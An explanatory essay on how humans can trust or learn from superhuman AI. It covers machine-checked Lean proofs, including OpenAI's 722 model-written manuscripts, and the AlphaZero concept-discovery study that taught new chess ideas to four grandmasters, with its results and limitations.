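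### Proofs that nobody has read yet

Software can check mathematical proofs. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. This check requires no insight, and a person who trusts the software can accept the result without following the proof.

Proof-checking software has already helped where human referees could not fully verify a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pile of oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees were only 99% certain it was correct. In 2014 Hales and his collaborators completed a version that software could check.

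Mathematicians now face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. At one week each, a specialist would need almost 14 years to read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that, according to the company, the results without a formal proof could contain errors. People still have to check those results, while Lean can check the steps of the others before anyone understands them.

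People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, in Lean's standard library, dividing any number by zero gives zero, a convention that simplifies some proofs but might surprise a reader who did not know it. But reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof. Mathematicians have hardly had time to study the manuscripts, so the manuscripts are not evidence that the proofs are beyond human understanding.

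### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Researchers have also tried to teach people new ideas from a superhuman program. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that it had developed many internal patterns that correspond to human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. This suggests that two very different learners can arrive at some of the same concepts if they study the same thing, which would give a teacher shared concepts to start from.

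In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that humans did not have. AlphaZero internally represents each chess position as a list of thousands of numbers. The team compared the lines of play it chose with weaker ones it had considered, and looked for a small set of weights on those numbers that scored positions in the chosen line higher than positions in the rejected ones. Each set of weights was a candidate concept.

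The researchers filtered the candidate concepts by trying to teach them to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. To ensure that this student had something to learn, they kept a concept only if the student disagreed with the full program about the best move in more than 80% of the positions that illustrated it. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also checked that examples of a concept taught the student more than random positions did. Finally, they tested for novelty by keeping only concepts that matched AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

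Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to tempt Black into advancing a pawn by one square, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Only the pawn's position differed, but its advance weakened Black's king enough that White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

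| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts once, their totals imply at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, though less clearly so.

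The experiment had no comparison group that studied other positions. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and the later puzzles may have been easier for some of them. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the test did not show whether anyone played better chess afterwards. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and four participants are too few to show much more than that.

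The results are still encouraging, because the grandmasters seem to have learned something from a superhuman player through examples alone. But the team had selected concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn. It also chose world champions because it expected only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn anything new. Chess also removes several of the usual obstacles. The program and the grandmasters share a board, rules and an aim, so nobody has to work out what a move refers to or what counts as winning.
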